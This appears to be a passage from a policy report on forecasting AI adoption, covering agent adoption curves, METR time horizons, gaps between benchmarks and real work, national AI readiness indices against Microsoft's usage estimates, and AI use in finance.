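Roman and Bertolotti chose the parameters to illustrate these patterns rather than estimating them from AI data. Their closest real-world comparison is with trading in NFTs, a type of digital collectible, and the resemblance is visual. Lichtenberg puts companies' worldwide AI investment at more than $1 trillion for 2026, but that figure can't be compared with the model's threshold because the model does not measure investment in dollars. The model also could not predict when a bust would happen, since two simulations with almost identical starting points soon diverge.

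This work gives planners a reason to include, alongside the rising curves, one scenario in which use stalls or drops for a year or two, even though nobody has a sound way to calculate its probability.

### Growth rates borrowed from somewhere else

There is no long record of agent adoption, so forecasters often borrow a growth rate. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) estimates how exposed 236 occupations in five American regions are to agents that can do whole jobs. It scores each occupation by how much of its work agents could do from start to finish, then multiplies that score by a logistic curve of agent adoption in the region. A result of 0.35 or more counts as "moderate risk". In the San Francisco Bay Area, 70.8% of the occupations reach that level in 2027.

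Gupta and Kumar set the Bay Area's growth rate at 0.85 a year, a value they chose between two bounds. The lower bound, 0.25, comes from fitting a curve to nine years of McKinsey surveys about AI in general. The upper bound, about 2.1, comes from Gartner's prediction, which outsiders cannot score, that agents would be in 40% of business applications by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%.

The upper bound also contains a mathematical error. A growth rate of 2.1 is correct for an exponential curve that rises eightfold in a year, from 5% to 40%. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the same rise needs a rate of about 2.5.

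The result for 2027 depends largely on which bound is used. Gupta and Kumar report that only 2.5% of Bay Area occupations are at moderate risk by then with a growth rate of 0.40, compared with 87.3% at a rate of 1.20. They say this range covers the rate of about 0.13 that they fitted to job advertisements, but its lowest value is three times as high. If the McKinsey rate of 0.25 replaces 0.85 in their formula, no occupation reaches the threshold by 2027.

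Gartner's prediction and this study are not fully independent evidence, because Gartner's figure helped to make 0.85 look moderate. A planner who sees that they agree may therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

Gupta and Kumar also assume an earlier start, faster growth and a higher ceiling for the Bay Area than for the other regions. The lag of two to three years between regions, which they treat as their central empirical finding, follows from these assumptions.

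The curve puts agent adoption in the Bay Area at about 62% in early 2025, while KPMG's survey found that 11% of large American companies were deploying agents in the first quarter of that year. The Bay Area is surely ahead of the country, but probably not by that much. Part of the gap may come from the survey that Gupta and Kumar used to date the middle of their curve. That survey also reported 62%, but its figure included enterprises that were only experimenting with agents.

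Employment data so far provide little support for the scores. Across 296 pairs of occupation and region, Gupta and Kumar found no significant link between a higher score and job losses from 2023 to 2024. Employment fell in some exposed industries in 2025, especially in the Bay Area, though interest rates and other causes could explain part of that. To their credit, Gupta and Kumar published the null result and the range of outcomes, and stated what job figures to expect the next year if the scores are right.

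Borrowing parameters from another country carries the same risk. Langrené and colleagues describe models that estimate p, q and the market potential separately for each country, because national characteristics affect all three. A ministry without its own data on adoption over time could use the American growth rate of about 0.4 to 0.5 as one scenario, add a slower and a faster one, and replace these scenarios as soon as it has two comparable surveys.

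## Inferring deployment from what models can do

Adoption curves reflect a better model only after firms start using it. For earlier warning, planners can use models' test results to estimate when organisations will deploy them. This method is good at ruling out early dates, because few organisations will keep giving models a task they fail at. It is much worse at predicting when use will begin, because better models speed up some of the steps between testing and everyday use far more than others.

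### From a test result to everyday use

The hypothetical referral tool had passed the first two steps, capability and release, by October 2026. The first hospital began using it sixteen months later, after three more steps: integration, reliability and permission to act. For integration, the hospital had to connect the tool to its patient records and train staff. For reliability, it had to find out whether the tool was right often enough on the hospital's own letters, including bad scans, to save more time than staff spent checking it. For permission to act, someone with the authority had to decide what the tool may do without a nurse's approval.

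Test scores provide little information about these later steps. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 study of software changes that AI agents wrote and that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of these changes, so a forecaster who treated the pass rate as the share of usable work would have overestimated that share by about a factor of two.

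### What a time horizon measures

The test result planners see most often is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by the average time it takes paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to its success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

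GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. Its reliability varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who can identify the reliable third can delegate those tasks long before the average success rate looks good enough.

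The professionals started without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could finish in two hours. An experienced employee might need much less time. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the results. For these reasons, METR rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate every job with an eight-hour day.

### The 2026 revision and the faster trend

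In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives estimates, from before and after the revision, of how long the 50% horizon took to double. The last column extends each revised trend by one year from Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model with a revised horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

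| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth in a year, revised | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

Progress has sped up, so the answer depends heavily on the starting year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But part of the change between the two columns comes from the switch to a new set of tasks. One version of GPT-4 scored 57% lower on the new set than on the old one, and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which steepens the line between them. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly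 different mix of difficulty.

All three forecasts in the last column are above 16 hours, the length beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable. The tasks therefore can't show which of the three trends held in 2026.

### Why the tasks no longer measure the strongest models well

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails about half the time, and the strongest models now fail few of its tasks. METR also timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. Even for Opus 4.5, the revised estimate has a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

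With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis also matter more. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Planners can therefore trust the pace of growth, once the starting year is settled, more than any single model's horizon.

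On 20 November 2026 METR published its latest statement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR has now included much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Growth is still exponential on the tasks with checkable answers, but models did much worse on those that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

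Models are improving at such work too. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But the usual training method, which rewards a model for right answers, is hard to apply where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right. Much office work is hard to check in this way, so forecasters should not apply the doubling time for software to it.

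### Fifty per cent, eighty per cent and a hundred steps

Few organisations would let a system act alone if it failed half the time, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, which is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Extending the curve behind these figures to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about half a minute. For Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was just over three hours, a curve of the same shape gives a 99% horizon of under four minutes. These 99% figures are only illustrative. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

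Even a small error rate per step makes long jobs unreliable. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, any mistake spoils the result, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. The agent finishes the job correctly about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, but if the job takes 1,000 steps, its success rate falls to about 37%.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. If a second program or a person catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, an agent with 99% reliability per step performs like one with 99.9%. Firms can therefore deploy agents earlier than the raw scores suggest when checking is quick, as it is for code with good tests, but they have to wait for better models when checking takes as long as the work.

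The success rate an agent needs depends on whether someone checks its output before it is used. According to a passage in Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a researcher who reviews everything can keep the good half of an agent's output and discard the rest, but unsupervised commercial use needs a success rate between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the field. The passage gives no data for that range, and firms can often calculate their own threshold. The shop with the refund agent, for example, breaks even when the agent is right 87.5% of the time.

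### Checking the benchmark against real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports agents' success rates on tasks from the company's own researchers, which allows a test of how far benchmark results carry over. The first two rows below are from that paper. The last two come from drawing a METR-style curve through the first two, treating the tasks as three and six hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
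|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 55 minutes | about 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 17 minutes |

The 80% row is extrapolated a long way from tasks of two hours or more, but it agrees with another estimate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes inside Google. In seven months, the tasks worth trying with a person on hand became about two and a half times as long, while the tasks an agent could do reliably alone hardly lengthened. Supervised use will therefore probably grow much faster than unsupervised use.

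Naam compares these figures with 80% horizons estimated from benchmark scores. The benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people new to the task, and an expert might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference still leaves a gap of three to four times. Researchers may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down and make progress look slower than it is. Naam's criticism is still sound for anyone who uses METR's time horizons to forecast what a firm can leave to an agent.

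Success also varies between kinds of work within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to fix. A ministry will get a better forecast by listing the tasks in a field and asking about each than by asking when agents will "do research" or "do accounting".

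### Whether organisations or models set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to stay slow because better models do not shorten the time organisations need to change how they work or, where mistakes can injure people, to show that a system is safe. The record for American firms fits this view so far. METR's time horizons have grown severalfold each year since 2023, but AI adoption among these firms has not sped up, as it should have if capability drove the number of firms that adopt. Within firms, however, daily use has grown quickly, as has the share of research work that Claude leads at Anthropic.

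Those who expect fast diffusion argue that AI increasingly does the integration work itself, and cite software as an example. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents make each researcher more than twice as productive. Researchers' own estimates in two reports were about fourfold and twofold, but METR (2026) notes that both reports advise great caution in interpreting them.

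Stronger evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on access to the company's internal data. METR concluded, as quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

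Even if METR is right, AI can spread easily within an AI company, which can test its products automatically, needs no regulator's approval for its internal tools, and employs the people who build the agents. Suppose the hospital's 16 months consist of six for connecting the tool to its records, two for training staff, and eight for safety trials and approval, one after another. If agents did the connecting ten times faster, the wait would shrink to 10.6 months. A software firm that had only the six months of connecting to do would finish in about 18 days. AI can greatly speed up its own integration, but it can save at most the time that integration would have taken.

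The fast-diffusion side also cites *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the loss (here log-perplexity) measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code, alongside a proposal for shared limits on AI development. Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

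In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the fast phase is partly a company catching up, and it may not last. OpenAI gives a similar explanation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company credits long-term research and investment in computing power, and automation only in part.

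The loss can also fail to track usefulness. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they are almost three years apart. METR's time horizons doubled several times in those years because of improvements at later stages of training. A faster fall in the loss is a sign that stronger models are coming, but it doesn't show when a hospital will use them, which depends on approvals, patient records and liability.

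Researchers looking at the same developments still make forecasts that differ by a decade or more. In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Recent breakthroughs in mathematics were a major reason for the change. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, several other forecasters shortened their timelines in the same weeks, many of them in response to METR's report on Anthropic. Planners should not count each of these changes as separate evidence, since many were reactions to the same largely redacted document.

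In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil too has moved to a shorter timeline since a 2025 interview with Patel, when Erdil thought the full automation of remote work was about 30 years away.

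Mathematics is a weak basis for forecasting deployment because a computer can check a proof, as it can test code, but most jobs offer no such check. Still, if Patel is right, systems that could do much of the integration work will exist before the near term ends in 2030. Erdil's median is ten years later, but the 20% chance is large enough to justify a fast scenario beside the central forecast. In either case, the hospital in the example would still need eight months for trials and approval.

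### Models that companies keep to themselves

Forecasts based on capability usually rely on public models, but the strongest models are not public. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's test scores include three internal models better than any it has released. Axios (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that some are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

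AI companies use their models internally before releasing them. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at customer prices, up 62% in a month, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. Surveys of firms and workers will barely show this use because it involves few people.

Because companies have unreleased models, planners concerned with hospitals or shops may see public use lag further behind capability than it has so far, or jump if a company releases several improvements at once. For regulators of AI companies, the most advanced deployment may happen inside a company before any product goes on sale. METR's chart covers only some public models, so it doesn't show this internal use. Regulators have to ask each company how many agents it has working internally and with what permissions.

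## Judging whether a country is ready

New models reach most countries at about the same time, but electricity, internet access, skills and laws differ greatly from country to country. Ministries often judge these conditions from a published readiness index. The two main indices are good at separating rich countries from poor ones but bad at predicting which well-prepared countries will use AI most. A planner can learn more from a country's separate scores for using AI and for governing it than from its overall rank.

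### How the two main indices are built

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) released its AI Preparedness Index in June 2024, scoring 174 economies in four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. According to the IMF's technical note *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, the scores describe conditions in 2023 and combine official statistics with surveys of people's perceptions. NDTV's *International Monetary Fund maps 174 countries artificial intelligence readiness* gives scores of 0.80 for Singapore, 0.78 for Denmark, 0.77 for the United States, 0.63 for China and 0.49 for India.

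These scores are now out of date, so they can show where a country started but not what it has done since. In launch text reproduced in infoDOCKET's *New Research Tool* (2024), the IMF warns against equating low preparedness with high risk. Many poorer countries lack the infrastructure and skilled workers to benefit from AI, but they also have fewer of the high-skilled jobs that AI is likely to disrupt first.

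The more recent index is the Government AI Readiness Index 2025 from Oxford Insights, a British think tank. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 governments on 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars. Earlier editions assessed how ready governments were to use AI in public services. This edition assesses how far they can harness AI to benefit the public, so it also covers each country's AI industry and how its government handles AI's harms.

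The overall score weights the six pillars unequally, so the United Kingdom scores 77.75 overall even though its pillars average 80.9. The weights in the table below reproduce the published overall scores of eight countries, from the United States to Peru, to within about a hundredth of a point, so they are almost certainly the ones Oxford Insights used.

| Pillar | What it covers | Weight | United States | Denmark | United Arab Emirates |
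|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | Computing power, networks, data | 25% | 91.8 | 59.5 | 73.8 |
| Development and diffusion | AI industry, skills, use by researchers and firms | 25% | 88.2 | 58.9 | 57.3 |
| Governance | Principles and structures that protect people's rights | 15% | 82.5 | 94.0 | 72.5 |
| Public sector adoption | The government's own use of AI, online services | 15% | 92.9 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
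| Policy capacity | National AI policy, resources, international co-operation | 10% | 92.5 | 92.5 | 73.0 |
| Resilience | Handling of social, economic and security risks | 10% | 78.3 | 90.0 | 43.2 |
| Overall score | | 100% | 88.4 | 74.7 | 69.9 |
| Overall rank | | | 1st | 11th | 19th |

Half of a country's score in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index depends on infrastructure and the AI industry. Governance carries only 15% of the weight, although CADE's *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* concludes from the index that governance matters more than technology alone.

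### What the indices leave out

Neither index measures how many ordinary people use AI. Oxford Insights counts use by researchers and local businesses within one pillar, while the IMF's four areas cover only the conditions for use.

The policy capacity pillar seems to depend heavily on what a government has published. Egypt scores a perfect 100 and Switzerland 39, but Egypt's civil service is probably not more than twice as capable. Jamaica rose from 122nd to 99th overall, and Iida and colleagues link its stronger readiness to a new national AI strategy. Training inspectors takes much longer than publishing a strategy, which a government can do in a year.

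Outside researchers also have trouble scoring governments that publish little. Iida and colleagues rank China 8th but say its true position is probably higher, because they have limited access to data on what its government has deployed.

Ranks can also move when nothing in the country has changed. Oxford Insights published the index in December 2025, found errors in the scores and replaced it in January. Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026) reported the Philippines in 49th place, but the corrected table puts it 43rd. A minister who had promised to gain five places would have met that target through the correction alone. The index also has a new research question, so its ranks can't safely be compared with those of earlier years.

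### Testing readiness against use

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI in each of 147 economies. The world figure was 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The table compares Oxford Insights' ranks with Microsoft's rates for that quarter, as reported in Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*, Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* and VietNamNet's *Việt Nam đứng sau một nước Đông Nam Á*.

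| Country | Readiness rank | Share using generative AI, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 33.0% |
| France | 2 | 49.6% |
| Germany | 6 | 32.3% |
| Singapore | 7 | 64.3% |
| Denmark | 11 | 32.4% |
| Ireland | 17 | 49.9% |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 | 73.3% |
| Brazil | 22 | 20.2% |
| Thailand | 34 | 13.4% |
| Viet Nam | 45 | 27.9% |
| Costa Rica | 79 | 29.7% |

The United States ranks first on readiness and 21st on use, while the United Arab Emirates ranks 19th on readiness and first on use. Readiness and use are nearly unrelated across the 20 governments that Oxford Insights ranks highest. The rank correlation between readiness and use in the first quarter of 2026 was about 0.06, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Leaving out China, where the figures for use are doubtful, raises it only to 0.10.

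Across the full range of countries, readiness does matter. Nearly all of the top 20 had above-average rates of use compared with the world as a whole. iAfrica's *South Africa Leads Africa in Generative AI Adoption* reports rates below 8% in Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda, which rank between 91st and 113th on readiness. A planner can use the index to place a country in a broad group, but needs a national survey to set the baseline for a forecast.

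### Why the United States is first on readiness and 21st on use

The United States ranks first mainly because it builds AI. It leads China, its nearest rival, by more than 13 points on each of the two most heavily weighted pillars, "infrastructure" and "development and diffusion". But people can use AI built and hosted abroad, so an office worker in Dublin can open ChatGPT as easily as one in Chicago. Microsoft's British report, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is causing a workforce rupture among British businesses*, also distinguishes building frontier models from everyday use, and argues that the UK can benefit without leading in model development.

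Changing the weights would not fix the mismatch. Without those two pillars, the United States would fall behind Denmark and France, but the Emirates would still be well below all three. Even on public sector adoption, the Emirates' best pillar, the top country is Estonia, which was not among the 25 countries with the highest use in early 2026.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the Emirates' lead to early preparation and public trust. The country appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and had used AI in public services for years before ChatGPT. About 67% of people there trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States. But the same survey found that average trust in Western Europe is about the same as in the United States, and usage is near 50% in Ireland, France and Norway. Trust may help explain the Emirates' lead, but it can't explain much of why usage is lower in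 the United States.

The causes of change in the rate are better documented for South Korea, where it rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. Microsoft credits the models' improvement in Korean, the Studio Ghibli-style images made with ChatGPT that went viral in April 2025, and the national AI committee the government set up that September, but it does not separate their effects. On a benchmark based on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75, and GPT-5 100. An index of government readiness would not capture a viral image style or a foreign company's improvement in Korean.

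AI adoption also varies widely between American states and counties, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. The Emirates and Singapore are small, rich and mostly urban, so comparing them with a large American city may be more informative than comparing them with the United States as a whole.

Part of the mismatch may come from measurement. In the population survey, 55% of American adults used AI outside work, far above Microsoft's 33.0%. Microsoft's ranking is still right if it undercounts every country equally, but if it undercounts Americans more than others, the United States should rank higher than 21st.

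### What Microsoft's figures miss

Microsoft estimates each country's AI use by modelling telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company adjusts this data for the country's population, internet access, and mix of devices and operating systems. According to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, anyone who visits one of 19 tracked AI tools even once counts as a user, so the figures don't measure how heavily people use the tools.

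The estimates rest mainly on data from Windows computers and Microsoft products such as Bing and Copilot, with partial coverage of Apple machines, according to Newsbeast's *Δύο ταχυτήτων ο πλανήτης στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Microsoft therefore has to infer how people behave on devices it hardly observes. The estimates are probably weakest where people go online mostly by phone, which is common in poorer countries. Newsbeast adds that there are no firm data for Russia, Iran and China, and that the Emirates are an important Microsoft partner, with $15 billion in planned investment from the company. That relationship is a reason to check the Emirates' figure against a second source, though it doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

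China has the largest known discrepancy. Microsoft put China's usage rate at 16.4% in the first quarter of 2026, or about 160 million of the roughly 970 million people aged 15 to 64. TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) reports that Chinese AI apps had 499 million monthly users in May, including 382 million for Doubao, the largest. Even if a fifth of the 499 million were outside that age range, the rate would be about 41%, and if none were, about 51%.

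Microsoft accepts that its coverage is incomplete. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that Microsoft's next edition will include more AI services, which should raise China's rate in particular. As with the Census Bureau's new wording, a jump in the measured rate at that point will not mean that actual use has risen as much.

### The gap between North and South

Microsoft divides the world into a Global North and a Global South. The split follows wealth more than geography, since the North includes the United Arab Emirates and Singapore.

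| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap between North and South grew by 2.8 points while the ratio barely moved, because use rose by about a quarter in both groups (26% in the North and 24% in the South) and the North started higher. If both had grown by exactly 25%, the gap would have widened from 9.8 to about 12.3 points, which is almost all of the observed change. Microsoft wrote that use in the North was growing more than twice as fast, which is true in percentage points but not relative to each group's starting level.

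The gap in percentage points is the better measure of how many people are missing out. For planning, it can help to express the gap as a delay. Use in the South will reach the North's mid-2026 rate in four years if it keeps rising by about 3 points a year, or in a little under three if it keeps growing by 24% a year. A typical government in the South could therefore expect its country to reach that rate between early 2029 and mid-2030.

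Internet access seems to account for much of the gap in AI use between the North and the South. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. In the first quarter of 2026, about 31% of people online in the North used AI, compared with 23% in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and the 23% stayed the same, its overall rate of AI use would be 21% instead of 15.4%, closing just under half of the gap. This result partly reflects Microsoft's method, which uses internet access to calculate the estimates.

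China's undercount could matter even more. The three rates for the second quarter imply that the North has about a fifth of the world's working-age people. China has nearly that many, so Microsoft must count it in the South, where it makes up almost a quarter of the working-age population. If China's true rate is between 40% and 50%, the South's rate is 5 to 8 points higher than Microsoft's figure, and the gap with the North is about 5 to 7 points instead of 12.6. Rates in the rest of the South would not change, so a ministry in Nairobi or Dhaka should plan on figures for its own country rather than an average that depends so much on China.

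### Readiness to use AI and readiness to govern it

Denmark and the United Arab Emirates show why a planner should judge the two kinds of readiness separately. The Emirates have the highest AI use in the world and the second-highest score for public sector adoption, but their resilience score of 43 is below Ethiopia's 49, although fewer than 8% of working-age Ethiopians use AI. Denmark has the highest resilience score, 90, and is joint third on governance, but fewer than a third of its working-age people use AI.

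Denmark can therefore concentrate on skills and on getting useful systems into offices and schools, because it has institutions to deal with the problems that follow. In the Emirates, a flaw in a popular chatbot or agent would reach most of the working-age population, so monitoring and incident response are more urgent than promoting use. Some of the Emirates' low score may reflect a deliberate choice of light rules. Microsoft praises the country for guidelines that gave firms clear direction without "compliance paralysis". But Iida and colleagues say they count voluntary rules as well as laws, so choosing light rules shouldn't by itself lower a country's score much.

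Kenya's governance score of 71 is almost the same as the Emirates', and its resilience score, also 71, is far higher. Only 8.7% of its working-age people used generative AI in early 2026, so it has some time to find out whether its rules work before most people depend on AI. High governance scores still need checking, since they can reflect plans that nobody has carried out. In sub-Saharan Africa, 13 national strategies include a commitment to monitor AI's risks, but only four include a detailed method for assessing them.

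*AGILE Index 2025* (2025), a second index devoted to governance, can serve as a cross-check. It uses 43 indicators but covers only 40 countries, so it leaves out most of the governments with the least capacity.

### What a government with little capacity can do first

Denmark scores high on governance partly because it belongs to the EU. Iida and colleagues attribute the bloc's strength in governance to its shared AI legislation, which no member had to write alone. A government with few officials who understand AI can copy that approach on a smaller scale by borrowing rules, sharing staff and using powers it already has.

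Purchasing is usually the easiest power for a government to use. A finance ministry can ask every department to list the AI systems it pays for, what data they read and what they can change. It can then add a few standard terms to new contracts, requiring suppliers to keep logs, report serious failures within a set number of days, and get written consent before enabling a system to take new kinds of action. A state that buys tax software for two million taxpayers has some bargaining power over the supplier even if it has no AI law. Purchasing rules cover the systems the government is responsible for, but not the chatbots people use at home.

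The next step is to adopt a method for assessing risk, since few of the African strategies include one. A smaller state has little reason to invent its own. Peru and Brazil revised their AI legislation in line with international standards, and a smaller state could adopt such a standard almost unchanged, then test it on the two or three systems on its purchasing list that affect the most people.

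Neighbouring countries can also share the work that needs specialists. The African Union has endorsed a continental AI strategy, and Caribbean governments worked with UNESCO on a regional policy roadmap. Ten small states that each paid for one engineer could staff a team that tests products for all of them. A shared team would also have more influence over foreign suppliers. This matters in Africa, where Microsoft estimates that use of the free Chinese chatbot DeepSeek is two to four times as high as in other regions.

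Guidance should start where people already use AI. Blu Radio reports that requests for help with schoolwork are 32% more common in the South than worldwide, according to Microsoft's Copilot data. Copilot users are probably not typical, but a page of advice for teachers costs little even if the figure is too high. The government could also add two questions to an existing household survey, asking whether people used an AI tool in the past month and whether they used it on a phone. The answers would give it a baseline that doesn't depend on Microsoft's adjustments.

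Some popular measures, such as regulatory sandboxes and new national strategies, can wait. In a sandbox, companies test products under a regulator's supervision, which takes skilled staff for each company. Brazil ranks 22nd on readiness and opened the first AI sandbox in Latin America, and it chose three companies to take part. A new national strategy can raise a country's rank quickly, but Iida and colleagues find that many countries still lack dedicated funding for AI. A country with a small budget would benefit more from one trained official who reads supplier contracts than from a second strategy.

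## Judging whether a sector and its regulator are ready

A national readiness score hides large differences between sectors. Bank supervisors already inspect the computer models banks use, while a benefits office in the same city may never have had to list its software. Planners therefore need to judge each sector separately, and five questions are enough to do so.

| Question | Where to look | Common mistake |
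|---|---|---|
| 1. How many organisations and workers use AI now? | Census Bureau and population survey rates by sector | Reading a share of firms as a share of workers |
| 2. How many will use it soon, and for what? | Firms' plans, pilots of agents | Counting every pilot as a future deployment |
| 3. What share of the uses is high-stakes? | Surveys by the sector's regulator, supplier contracts | Rating the whole sector instead of the task |
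| 4. Do organisations have the data and controls for those uses? | Audits, tests on live systems | Accepting managers' grades for their own work |
| 5. What can the regulator see? | The data it collects | Counting legal powers that nobody uses |

A use is high-stakes if a mistake, such as wrongly refusing someone a loan or missing an urgent referral, can do serious harm that is hard to reverse. Most hospital software is not high-stakes in this sense, but some retail software is.

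### Finance

Finance is among the heaviest users of AI in the United States. Allen estimates that about 30% of financial firms used AI at the end of 2025, compared with 33% of professional services firms and 18% of all firms. In the population survey, 63% of finance workers used generative AI in their jobs. Bonney and colleagues found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in finance, information and professional services used AI.

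American financial firms have recently adopted AI faster than they planned, but British evidence is more helpful for forecasting use because it covers agents. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents were already deploying agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

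Most of these agents recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. Only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments, even counting planned deployments.

These percentages come from few firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) had responses from 196 firms but bases most of its detailed findings on the 105 that completed the full survey, and it states that the results describe those firms, not the whole sector. Two per cent of 105 is about two firms, and even if the 105 were a random sample, the true share could be as high as 7%.

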